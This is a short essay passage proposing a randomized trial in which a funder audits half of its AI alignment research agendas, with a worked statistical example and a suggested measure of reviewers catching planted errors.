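Even careful records of a single audit can't show what would have happened without it. A funder with 40 agendas could do better by choosing 20 at random to audit now and leaving the rest until next year. The staff on the other 20 should spend as many hours reading new research as the audited staff spend on the audit, because any pause for thought might lead people to change their plans. If 10 of the audited agendas and 4 of the others then changed substantially, the result would be encouraging but not conclusive. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so several funders would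 have to pool their results.

The funder would also need to know whether the changes were improvements, because a persuasive but mistaken critic can also change where money goes. GiveWell might eventually learn from better surveys whether malaria in Chad was as bad as it now believes. Alignment has no equivalent measure of whether an agenda made AI safer, so the test would have to use a narrower one, such as how many planted errors reviewers catch in agents' papers before and after the audit.
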